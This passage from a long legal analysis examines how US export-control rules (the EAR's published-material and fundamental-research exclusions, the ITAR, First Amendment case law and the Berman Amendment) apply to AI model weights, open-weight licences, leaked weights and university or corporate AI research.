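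Neither exception covers model weights, but the firearms exception could be a template for one that did. It applies to files that a machine can use immediately, as weights are, but not to explanations written for people. The exclusion for published material is in BIS's own regulations, so BIS could add a paragraph keeping the weights of certain models subject to the EAR after publication. It would still have to create a licence requirement for those weights, since they have no entry on the control list, and it would face the constitutional objections discussed below.

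### What an open-weight release covers

A release under a permissive licence is the easiest case. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence the day after Anthropic received its letter. That licence lets anyone use, change and share the files. If an American developer did the same, its weights would clearly count as published. The developer would need no licence under the EAR for downloads in any country, and its foreign staff could work with the released weights freely. BIS could not restrict the weights by an is-informed letter under section 744.22, because that power covers only items subject to the EAR.

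The release covers only what the developer makes public. Many open-weight developers keep their training data and much of their training code private, and publishing the weights does not make these published. If an engineer privately explains to a foreign customer how her team fixed a failed training run, she may be passing on unpublished technology, although it is probably EAR99.

The same principle applies when a company publishes a detailed account of a model's architecture and training but not its weights. The company's staff can discuss everything in the account with anyone. The weights still count as unpublished, even if a rival with enough chips could use the account to train a similar model.

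Controls on hardware and on US persons also remain in place after publication. A Chinese company that wants to run GLM-5.2 on rented chips in Japan may still fall under the data centre rule. An American engineer would still need a licence to help a Chinese military-intelligence unit adapt an open model.

The timing of a government letter could matter. Suppose BIS learns that an American developer plans to publish a powerful model next week, and sends it a letter requiring a licence to export the weights. Until the release, the weights are unpublished, so the developer would need a licence to send a private copy to a partner in Germany. BIS's 2016 answer about journal papers implies that the developer could still post the weights publicly. BIS might reply that the definition covers only material that "has been made available", so the first upload is an export of unpublished software. The 2016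 answer supports the developer, but it is guidance about scientific papers, and no court has considered whether it applies to a model.

When BIS controlled closed weights in January 2025, its policy reason for not controlling open ones was that the economic and social benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The word "currently" allowed for a later change in that judgement. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the Trump administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

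Some officials later took a harder line on Chinese models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports suggestions that the administration would impose export controls and other restrictions on them in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. Export controls are poorly suited to keeping Americans from using Chinese models. When an American company downloads one, the weights enter the United States rather than leave it, and because they are published, the EAR do not restrict sending them on. The government would need a different legal authority to stop Americans from using them.

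### Licences with conditions and downloads that need approval

Many open-weight models come with conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, forbids most military uses, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, and withholds rights from individuals and companies based in the European Union. It is not settled whether a model released under such conditions counts as published under export controls.

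A ban on certain uses is probably compatible with publication, because the definition concerns restrictions on dissemination. A recipient who may not use a model for weapons can still give a copy to someone else. BIS's answer about copyright supports this reading, since copyright also limits what people may do with a book. Section 742.15(b) states that encryption source code can count as publicly available even if companies must pay a fee to sell products developed with it. But that provision applies only to encryption, and one could argue that BIS wrote it because the general definition would not have allowed such a fee.

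A ban on passing on copies is harder to reconcile with the definition. The comparison with copyright is also weaker here, because a reader can repeat a copyrighted book's ideas to anyone, but someone who downloads weights can hardly pass on what they contain without copying the file. A licence that excludes particular users falls somewhere in between. Europeans, for example, can easily find copies of Llama 4, but Meta has not given them permission to use it.

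Weights that require approval to download may not count as available to the public. If a website asks for a name and an email address and then approves everyone, the requirement makes little practical difference. In February 2023, by contrast, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers whose applications it approved. The rule on conferences suggests that access can be open even when people are selected by scientific competence, but BIS wrote that rule for gatherings, where seats are limited, and a website has no such limit.

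The table gives the most likely result for several sets of terms.

| Terms of the release | Can the public get the weights? | Can recipients pass them on? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military use forbidden | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Copies must carry the same licence | Yes | Yes, on the same terms | Probably |
| Form to fill in, with automatic approval | Yes | Yes | Probably |
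| Some countries' residents excluded | Most people | Not to those residents | Unclear |
| Anyone may download, but nobody may share copies | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Approved researchers only, who may share copies | Not directly | Yes | Doubtful |
| Approved researchers only, who must keep the weights secret | No | No | No |

A developer that screens downloads by nationality out of concern about export law weakens its claim that the weights are available to the public, which makes export law more likely to apply. This matters little for now, because unpublished weights are EAR99 at most. It would matter more if BIS put weights back on the control list or sent the developer a letter imposing a license requirement.

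### Whether Fable 5 was published

Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public but kept its weights private. Harvard Law Review calls section 734.7 a "plausible out" for the company and describes it as an exception for widely disseminated software.

The argument is strongest as a reply to the government's theory, which required Commerce to say that customers received the model when they used it. If they did, Anthropic had made the model available to anyone who opened an account, much as a journal is available to anyone who subscribes. It would be odd if using the model revealed its technology to each customer but did not make that technology public when millions of people could become customers.

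The argument is much weaker if "the model" means the weights and code. Anthropic gave no customer either of these, so it had not made them available to the public. Even if customers received the running system, they could not pass it on, and Anthropic does not offer its models in some countries, including China. The exclusion fits Mythos 5 even less well, because Anthropic gave only selected partners access to it. The better reading is that neither model was published, although no court has ruled on this.

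### Leaked weights and modified models

About a week after Meta began sharing its first Llama model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. The test in section 734.7 is whether material has been made available to the public, and the section does not specify who must have made it available. On a literal reading, weights can count as published even if someone stole them and released them against their owner's wishes.

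A commenter pointed out this gap, noting that the proposed definition did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed in its 2016 rule and added that other laws deal with such cases. For example, a thief may have committed computer crimes or stolen trade secrets. BIS did not say whether stolen material stays subject to the EAR after it appears online.

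In 2015, the State Department proposed a stricter rule for the ITAR. Under the text reproduced by Export Law Blog, technical data would not be in the public domain if someone had released it without permission from one of several government offices. The blog objected that a person who found a picture of a fighter jet online could not know whether an official had approved its release. State left the provision out of the definitions it adopted in 2016, and BIS never proposed an equivalent. This supports the view that leaked weights count as published, but the question remains open, so a researcher who forwarded leaked weights to a colleague abroad could not be sure whether she was exporting an item subject to the EAR.

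A closed model fine-tuned from an open one is easier to classify, because fine-tuning produces new weights, which are unpublished until their owner releases them. BIS took the same view in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule included a special exemption for closed models built on open ones, which would have been unnecessary if those models had inherited the open model's published status.

Some developers store their fine-tuning in a separate file, called an adapter, which contains only the changes to the original model. The original then remains published, and only the adapter is subject to the EAR. A user who only converts published weights to another file format, or rounds them so that the model runs on a smaller computer, has probably not created anything new for export purposes.

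### Bernstein, Junger and the encryption rules

BIS could change the definition of "published", but the First Amendment's protection of free speech might limit how far it could go. The main precedents come from disputes in the 1990s over encryption, which the government then treated as a military technology.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper describing it, along with its source code. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for both. He sued in 1995, and the trial court held that the source code was speech and that the licensing requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until the government gives permission. When the Commerce Department took over most encryption controls at the end of 1996, the case continued against that department.

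In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, two to one. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations" (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The code kept its protection even though it could also make a computer encrypt messages. The panel found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and lacked adequate safeguards, such as prompt court review. It limited its ruling to source code and did not decide whether object code was speech.

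The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The litigation continued after the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of enforcement. Rozenshtein incorrectly writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein after the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion.

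Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code without a licence, but would need one to export the same code electronically. He lost in the trial court, which considered source code too functional to count as speech.

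In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code as an "expressive means" of exchanging information and ideas about programming. But it did not decide whether the licensing rule was constitutional. The government had just changed the rule, so the court sent the case back to the trial court. It noted that the code's practical function would matter in weighing the government's interests.

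*Junger* remains binding in the Sixth Circuit. The *Bernstein* opinion has no legal force, although other courts often cite it. No binding decision from either case bars the government from requiring an export licence to publish code.

The government changed the rules while these cases were under way. Until 2000 a programmer could send encryption source code abroad in a printed book but generally needed a licence to post it online. Supporters of the encryption program PGP therefore exported its code as printed books, which volunteers in Europe scanned into a computer. From January 2000 people could post source code online without applying for a licence if they told the government where to find it. In 2021 BIS dropped the notification requirement for code that uses standard cryptography.

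### The argument that licensing weights restrains speech

In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned the Commerce Department that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights raise First Amendment problems. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had represented Bernstein, took a similar position after the Anthropic letter. EFF accepts that the risks of advanced AI may justify limited regulation, but argues that restricting access to models raises the same concerns about speech as the encryption controls did. The argument against a licence requirement for publishing weights has four premises:

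1. Publishing weights is a form of speech.
2. A rule that requires government permission before publication is a prior restraint.
3. A prior restraint needs strict safeguards, which export licensing lacks.
4. The government cannot show a danger serious and immediate enough to justify the restraint anyway.

Rozenshtein rejects the claim that publishing weights is generally speech. People write source code partly for other people to read, but weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't understand by looking at them. Their main use is to make a computer do something. He accepts that the academic papers and source code behind a model may be protected, as Bernstein's were.

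Supporters of treating model weights as speech can argue that researchers share them to let others check and build on their work. Rozenshtein responds with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new kind of padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but this doesn't make the padlock speech. If it did, almost any object or act would count as speech, because it conveys information about itself.

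The First Amendment could protect weights even though people can't read them. A digital film is also a long list of numbers that nobody can read, but the First Amendment protects it because a computer can play it as a film. Weights likewise produce text when a computer runs them, although the text depends heavily on the user's question, and no author chose the words in advance. Rozenshtein concedes that restricting weights could violate the rights of people who want to use a model, much as a ban on selling a video game would, but he argues that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. That argument was stronger in 2024 than after June 2026, when government action led a company to switch off cloud access to two models overnight.

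A recent decision about gun files makes the claim harder to prove. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and in 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to unlicensed people in the state. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause wrote for the Third Circuit that purely functional code "with no actual or intended expressive use" falls outside the First Amendment. The company lost because its complaint did not give enough facts about its files for the court to tell whether they were expressive. It had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add them.

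Under this test, a university group that releases weights with a paper so that other scientists can study them would have a better case than a company that releases a coding assistant for people to run. But the test does not deny First Amendment coverage to all weights, and it binds only courts in the Third Circuit. The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without further evidence that it is expressive. The company says the appeals courts disagree on this.

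Even if weights are speech, the government could argue that it is regulating what they do rather than what they express. This argument succeeded in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* in 2001. The Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order was aimed at the program's function. However, that order followed a court hearing, whereas a licence requirement would make developers wait for a decision from officials before publishing.

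The argument against licensing is strongest on procedure. The Supreme Court has required systems that license speech to have clear standards, quick decisions and prompt court review. ECRA exempts BIS from the ordinary law on judicial review, and the letter to Anthropic did not explain what the company had to do to regain permission. Vagle's proposal to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights would answer much of this objection without settling whether weights are speech.

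Courts have reached different results when the government tried to block publications it considered dangerous. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. But in 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

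A restriction on a model that gave detailed, working help with a biological weapon might meet this burden if nothing comparable were publicly available. A rule covering every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would be harder to defend, since many of them would pose no such danger.

### The Berman Amendment

The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and expanded in 1994, bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds. The amendment still allows certain controls that date from an older export statute. Congress repealed most of that statute in 2018, so the scope of this exception is now uncertain.

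The EAR rested mainly on IEEPA from 2001 until 2018, when Congress passed ECRA, which the amendment does not limit. Harvard Law Review compares the amendment with section 734.7 because both reflect First Amendment values. But BIS can rewrite section 734.7 without Congress, while only Congress can repeal the amendment.

Legion LegalTech relied on the amendment in its lawsuit over the Anthropic letter, arguing that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. This argument was difficult because Lutnick's letter cited ECRA and a section of the EAR, not IEEPA. Legion could point out that the EAR still list IEEPA among their legal authorities, but the government needed only one valid basis for the letter. The amendment would have mattered if the court had found that ECRA did not support the letter and the government had then relied on IEEPA.

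Legion would then have had a helpful precedent from the same court, where a judge in 2020 blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because they probably violated the amendment by restricting the videos and other material that users share. The Treasury, however, reads the amendment as protecting only works that already exist when the transaction takes place. A finished weights file might meet that condition, but Anthropic never sent its weights to customers. It sent them answers, which were generated only after customers asked for them.

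## Fundamental research and its limits

The exclusion for published material comes too late for most scientific work. A research group may spend a year discussing its methods with foreign students and visitors before a paper appears, and under the deemed export rule each conversation could be an export. The EAR therefore also exclude technology and software that come out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish.

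### The directive of 1985

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology through universities. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The study concluded that the Soviet Union had obtained a significant amount of US technology, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication.

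President Reagan set the government's policy on fundamental research in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which appears in full in the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

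When national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the directive requires agencies to use classification. An agency must decide before it awards a grant whether the work should be classified, and must review its grants periodically after that. This protects researchers because an official must explicitly declare the information secret. If nobody has done so, the laboratory can stay open to everyone. The alternative would have been a large category of research that was unclassified but still restricted.

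The directive left some room for that middle category. It allows other restrictions if "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for them, and export control law is statutory. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early critique in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole. When a commenter told BIS that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it funds, BIS replied in its 2016 rule that this was incorrect, because it can also control unclassified technology.

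NSDD-189 is still in force, according to Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). But it is an instruction to federal agencies, so a researcher who wants to share unpublished work with a foreign colleague still has to meet the conditions in the regulations.

### The definition in section 734.8

Those conditions are in section 734.8 of BIS's EAR, titled *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. The current wording took effect in September 2016. Mayer Brown quoted the same definition as current law in March 2026, and Morrison Foerster does not list a change to it among the main provisions of the November rule.

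Paragraph (c) defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics that meets two conditions. Scientists must ordinarily publish results of that kind and share them widely with others in the field, and the researchers must not have agreed to any limits that serve proprietary interests or national security. Under paragraph (a), technology and software that arise during such research, or result from it, are not subject to the EAR if they are intended to be published. The phrase "arises during" means the exclusion can cover methods and intermediate findings as well as the final result.

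BIS first proposed to copy the definition in NSDD-189, including its reference to basic and applied research. It chose a shorter version because the meanings of those two terms vary between regulations and including them would not change the outcome. It added mathematics on the advice of one of its technical committees. BIS regards its definition as fully consistent with the directive's, so universities that use the older wording in their compliance programmes can keep it.

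The most important change for AI was the addition of software. The 2015 proposal covered only technology, and 32 commenters objected. Some argued that researchers may express their findings in computer language as well as in English. BIS agreed, so training code from a qualifying project is excluded, and so are weights, whether they count as technology or software.

The definition does not depend on where the research takes place. BIS presumes that research at an accredited US university is fundamental unless the project fails to meet the conditions. Research at companies and federal laboratories can qualify too. A separate exclusion for teaching covers catalogue courses and their associated teaching laboratories at academic institutions. A professor may describe unpublished results from her own laboratory in such a course. A doctoral student's thesis research, however, has to qualify as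 fundamental research.

### Why freedom to publish matters more than a paper

Under paragraph (b), technology counts as intended for publication "to the extent that the researchers are free to publish" it without restriction. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that research intended for publication qualifies even if no scientific journal accepts it.

The rule is workable because it depends on whether a professor is free to publish, which she can check at the start by reading the contract. She needs to know at the time of a conversation whether she may discuss an experiment with a Chinese student. If the answer depended on a published paper, she might have to wait a year for a journal's decision, and a rejection could turn a year of laboratory meetings into violations.

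Under the same test, a project does not qualify if its sponsor may suppress the results, even if the research group has always published often. BIS gives the example of a scientist in a company's basic research laboratory who works on high-powered lasers and wants to compare results with a Vietnamese colleague. Her results are subject to the EAR if the company's review allows it to withhold them, but not if the company has already cleared them and she intends to publish.

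Even when researchers are free to publish their results, a note to paragraph (a) makes those results subject to the EAR once the researcher, institution or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. A professor who plans to publish a training method, but then decides to keep it proprietary for a start-up, loses the exclusion for that method. The change is not retroactive, so explaining the method to a foreign student before that decision was not a violation, although she may need a licence to explain the next version. If she later drops the restriction, the method qualifies for the exclusion again.

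BIS applies this rule even when a researcher leaves a method out of a paper over security concerns, so the omitted method becomes subject to the EAR while the rest of the paper does not. An AI researcher who publishes a study of a new way to defeat models' safeguards but withholds the working details may then need to consider export law before emailing those details to a colleague in Paris, even though she could have posted them online without a licence. The rule is a sensible way to determine what is really open, but it places the burden on the more careful researcher.

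### Reviews before publication

Many sponsors want to see a paper before it goes to a journal. Paragraph (b) lists the reviews that leave the exclusion intact:

- a review solely to protect patent rights, if it delays publication only temporarily
- a sponsor's review solely to make sure that the paper does not accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied
- a review of work by scientists at a federal agency or a federally funded research centre, under that body's own system for releasing information

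The first two are narrow largely because of the word "solely". A company may remove its own secrets from a paper, but if it also considers whether to keep the researchers' new results as trade secrets, the research no longer counts as fundamental. BIS says this is true even if the company would need the researchers' cooperation to keep the results secret.

BIS also considered a broader condition, that researchers be free to publish without restriction "or delay". It dropped "or delay" after a commenter pointed out that papers are often delayed for reasons unrelated to their content.

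Government funding can bring stricter terms, such as a right to withhold permission to publish or a ban on foreign participants. Results under such terms still qualify as fundamental research once the researchers have satisfied all the government's national security controls and are free to publish. BIS describes a Defense Department contract that gives the department 90 days to review papers and requires its approval for any foreign national on the project. Researchers who follow those terms need not worry about the EAR, but those who break them by sharing the results privately may face penalties for an export violation as well as for breach of contract. A contract that merely reminds researchers to obey export control law does not impose a national security control.

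### What the exclusion leaves controlled

The exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs. Under Note 1 to paragraph (a), technology or software already subject to the EAR remains subject to them even if someone releases it for use in fundamental research. Suppose a chip company gives a university group a confidential design manual that the group may not publish. The manual remains subject to the EAR even if the group's findings are not. If it contains controlled technology, the company may need a licence before a Chinese member of the group reads it.

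The company can avoid the problem by letting the group publish the manual. BIS does not treat sharing proprietary information as subject to the EAR if the university may publish it freely.

Physical goods stay controlled whatever the purpose of the research. Two commenters asked BIS to exclude commodities that result from fundamental research, but BIS refused because the reasons for the exclusion apply only to technology and software. In BIS's example, American and British scientists can freely exchange results about the Marburg virus but need a licence to send a sample to Britain. Likewise, a US university needs a licence to lend a server containing advanced AI chips to a laboratory in Beijing, even if both will publish everything they do with it.

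In the EAR, "use" technology means information about operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A control on "use" technology applies only to information that covers all six, unless the control list entry names fewer. BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* explains that a foreign researcher who merely operates controlled laboratory equipment in the United States therefore needs no deemed export licence. The same reasoning applies to a student who runs programs on a university's AI chips.

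Losing the exclusion often has little practical effect. Most methods for training AI models are not on the control list, so a university can usually share them with a Chinese student without it. The exclusion matters much more to a group that designs advanced chips, because the list covers that technology.

### The narrower rule for weapons research

The ITAR, which cover weapons and military services, treat fundamental research as one kind of "public domain" information. The definition is now in section 120.34 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Public domain*, 2022). Its wording on research is the same as in 2016, when it was section 120.11 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Public domain*, 2016).

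| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the exclusion | Any researcher or institution that meets the conditions | Accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States |
| Fields | Science, engineering and mathematics | Science and engineering |
| Reviews expressly allowed | Patent reviews, reviews for a sponsor's own information, and certain federal reviews | None listed |
| Research with government access or publication controls | Can qualify once the researchers have met the controls and may publish | Does not qualify if the government funds it and specific controls apply |

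Companies, independent non-profit laboratories and British universities cannot rely on the ITAR's research exclusion, even if they publish everything. An American university loses the exclusion if it accepts "other restrictions on publication". The ITAR do not specify whether a short patent review counts as such a restriction.

The status of unpublished results under the ITAR is also somewhat uncertain. The ITAR define public domain information as information "which is published", and list fundamental research among the ways it can become available. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for research administrators, warns that unpublished results may not be in the public domain until a government agency approves their release. The Association of University Export Control Officers (AUECO) reports that research results are commonly taken to be outside the ITAR. This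 more generous reading fits the purpose of the exclusion better, since published results hardly need a separate rule for research, but a university that relies on it for a weapons-related project takes a risk.

The State Department's 2015 proposal to amend the ITAR also covered research. Eleven commenters warned BIS that the two agencies' different standards for prepublication review would make compliance difficult, and asked both to adopt the EAR standard. State also left the research provisions out in 2016.

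### The case of J. Reece Roth

The best-known prosecution of a university researcher under these laws was an ITAR case, described in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011). J. Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. He also owned a small share of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company run partly by his former student Daniel Sherman.

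In 2004 the US Air Force contracted the company to develop plasma actuators to control the flight of small military drones, and Roth worked on the project as a consultant. The first phase covered design, and the second was to test the actuators in a wind tunnel and on a non-military aircraft. Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase was subject to export controls, and the contract terms barred foreign nationals from the project.

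Roth nevertheless brought in Xin Dai, a Chinese graduate student. At first Dai worked at the university without access to the controlled data, while an American student handled it at the company. Dai later gained access to the project's weekly reports. When Roth proposed to replace him with an Iranian student, the matter reached the university's export control officer. Roth told her that the project was military but its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it on an upcoming trip to China.

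He traveled in May 2006 with a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports and a laptop containing a related proposal to a Pentagon research agency. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip. He also had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's address.

In 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, fifteen counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in January 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal that October, as Export Law Blog's *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal* (2011) reported.

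On appeal, Roth argued that the data was not yet military because the planned tests were on commercially available aircraft. The court disagreed because the project's final aim was to equip military drones, and the ITAR cover every stage of such a project. The court also held that the government had to prove that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the Munitions List, the ITAR's list of controlled articles.

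Roth had little basis for claiming the research exclusion, so his appeal did not test its limits. Under the ITAR, university research does not qualify if the government funds it and imposes specific controls on it, as it did here. Roth and Sherman had already written a paper on how plasma devices affect airflow, but publishing the general science did not exempt data from a later weapons project from control. A university group that trained a navigation model for military drones under similar terms would be in the same position, even if its first experiments used a hobbyist's drone.

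### Conditions attached to research money

The government has lately relied more on grant conditions than on changes to section 734.8. Congress barred the Defense Department from funding universities that conduct fundamental research with certain listed foreign entities, and extended these restrictions in the defence act for 2026, according to the Association of American Universities. The National Science Foundation plans a similar ban for its own grants from fiscal year 2027. Its policy will refer to lists that include Huawei and some Chinese universities, as AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reported.

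A university can therefore lose its funding over a project that is outside the EAR. A grant condition might also affect the exclusion itself, because section 734.8 gives restrictions on who may take part in research as an example of a national security control. A ban on working with listed institutions could arguably be such a restriction. Researchers who obey the ban and remain free to publish would still qualify for the exclusion.

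### The rule applied to AI research

No court or BIS guidance has applied section 734.8 to the training or testing of a frontier model. The following cases assume civilian work in the United States under the EAR.

A doctoral student who is a Chinese citizen on a student visa trains a language model on her university's cluster of H100s. Her group has no restrictions on publication and plans to release a paper, the code and the weights.

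According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a foreign graduate student needs no licence to work in a laboratory if the research is fundamental and the researchers also intend to publish the information they receive. Running programs on the laboratory's chips is not a release of technology, and the chips stay in the United States. The student could also discuss the results with colleagues while visiting China, since the exclusion does not depend on where the conversation happens. However, BIS advises researchers who talk to Chinese scientists to assume that someone will later question those scientists about anything of military value.

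It is less clear whether material that nobody has thought about publishing counts as fundamental research. A training run leaves behind logs, notes on failures and dozens of intermediate versions of the weights. The group is free to publish all of it, which satisfies the wording of paragraph (b), but BIS's answers to researchers also refer to an actual intention to publish. The rule does not settle what happens when the group has neither planned to publish the material nor decided to withhold it. A court could reasonably treat the material as part of open research, because the note on withheld results applies only when someone has decided to restrict them.

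**A sponsor can delay or block a paper.** A technology company might fund a university project on training methods under a contract that lets it review papers for 60 days. The project keeps the exclusion if the company may check only for patentable inventions or its own confidential information, but not if it may block a paper because the results are commercially valuable. Even if the company has never blocked a paper, the researchers were not free to publish while it had that right.

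Section 734.8 expressly permits only a temporary delay for patents, and sets no maximum length for it. A binding delay for commercial advantage, such as one that lets the company launch a product first, looks like a restriction accepted for proprietary reasons. The results would then be subject to the EAR until the delay ended, and would qualify for the fundamental research exclusion afterwards if the group was free to publish.

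It is also unclear how much of the project a veto affects. BIS states that the EAR apply to the information whose publication a review restricts, which suggests that only the blocked results lose the exclusion. But it adds that university research is not fundamental if the university accepts other restrictions at a sponsor's request, which suggests that the whole project loses it. A cautious university would keep such a veto out of the contract and check for private arrangements. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* warns that a "side deal" between a researcher and a sponsor can forfeit the exclusion even if the research contract does not mention it.

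When a university team agrees to test a developer's unreleased model for dangerous abilities under a confidentiality agreement, any confidential information the developer shares about the model is an input to the research. The fundamental research exclusion therefore does not cover that information unless the team is allowed to publish it.

Whether the team's findings qualify as fundamental research depends on its agreement with the developer. If the developer can only remove its own confidential information from the report, the findings can qualify. If the developer must approve the conclusions, they are subject to the EAR until it does. A contract can easily separate these two kinds of review, but they can be hard to separate in practice. For example, a description of how the team got past a safeguard may reveal how the safeguard works, and the developer could claim that as its own confidential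 information.

Section 734.8 fits this work badly in two other ways. It permits "a sponsor of research" to review findings for proprietary information, but the EAR do not make clear whether a developer that provides access but no money is a sponsor. The section also has no provision for the common practice of keeping a security flaw confidential until the developer has fixed it. A team that chooses to wait and still intends to publish has a good argument that it remains free to publish. If the agreement forbids publication for 90 days, however, the findings are restricted during that time on a literal reading. It would be sensible to treat an embargo for repairs like a short patent delay, but BIS has not written a rule that does so.

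A developer might give a professor a model's unreleased weights so she can study how the model represents facts, on condition that she does not share them. The weights are an input to her research and stay subject to the EAR, assuming they are technology or software. Her findings can still qualify as fundamental research if she is free to publish them.

If a researcher further trains a model that a developer gave her, the modified weights come out of her research but still contain most of what the developer supplied. She is not allowed to publish them, so they do not qualify for the research exclusion. She can ordinarily let a Chinese postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory use the original or modified weights without a licence, because no control list entry covers weights any more. But the research exclusion would not protect either set from a letter like the one that restricted Fable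 5.

The case is different if the developer plans to release the weights publicly next month and lets the professor publish them. The definition of published material covers some submissions to researchers conducting fundamental research, though its wording fits a manuscript or dataset better than a product launch. But BIS's answer about companies that let a university publish their proprietary information supports the professor's position.

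A university group might plan to publish a model's weights but first offer them to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Under a note to paragraph (b), research that its authors voluntarily submit to the US government for prepublication review counts as intended for publication when they release it in keeping with the review and any resulting controls.

The exclusion therefore covers the group after the release. The note is less clear about the weeks of testing, when foreign members of the group may still be working on the model. The better reading is that the group never lost the exclusion, because a voluntary review does not stop anyone from publishing. It would be strange if asking the government for advice gave researchers less freedom than not asking. But the note does not state this, and "when" could also mean that the exclusion begins only at release. It is also not certain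 that testing a model for hacking ability is a "prepublication review".

If CAISI finds a serious danger and the group agrees to withhold the weights, the weights become subject to the EAR from that point, though the group could still publish the rest of its work. An agreement to release the weights only to approved users would cause a similar problem, because the group could no longer publish them without restriction. OpenAI agreed in June to let the administration screen users of a new model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). For a company that sells access to a closed model, accepting such a condition does not change whether this exclusion covers the weights, because the company never intended to publish them.

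## When research inside a company becomes controlled development

Companies can do fundamental research too, so one team at an AI developer can produce both excluded and controlled knowledge in the same week. For example, it may find a better order in which to show a model its training data, and plan a paper about it. A few days later, it may work out settings that make the method succeed on 20,000 chips and that the company wants to keep from competitors. The EAR excludes the first result but not the second, even though the same people did the same kind of work.

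### The decision to keep a result secret

Under Note 2 to section 734.8(a), research results that fall within the general scope of the EAR become subject to the regulations once someone decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. The note describes research that starts out open, but research in a company usually starts out closed, because employment contracts forbid staff to disclose their work without permission. These researchers are not free to publish, so their results are subject to the EAR from the beginning. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) made this clearer in a separate paragraph on corporate research, which counted as fundamental "at such time and to the extent that" the researchers were free to publish. BIS removed that paragraph in 2016 but did not intend to change the scope of the exclusion, so the paragraph is still a useful guide.

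A company that wants the exclusion to apply from the first day has to give its researchers advance permission to publish. It can adopt a policy that lets a group publish whatever it finds, after a review limited to patents and to confidential information the company supplied. Note 2 applies whenever managers make an exception to that policy.

The note does not specify who in the company must decide, or what form the decision must take. A formal resolution would clearly count. An email from a research director telling the team to leave a formula out of the paper probably would too, since BIS accepts that a single researcher can make such a decision.

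"Proprietary" is best read here as "secret" rather than "owned." A company that patents a training method can stop others from using it, but technology contained in a patent or a published patent application is no longer secret and is outside the EAR.

### Why "development" marks a different line

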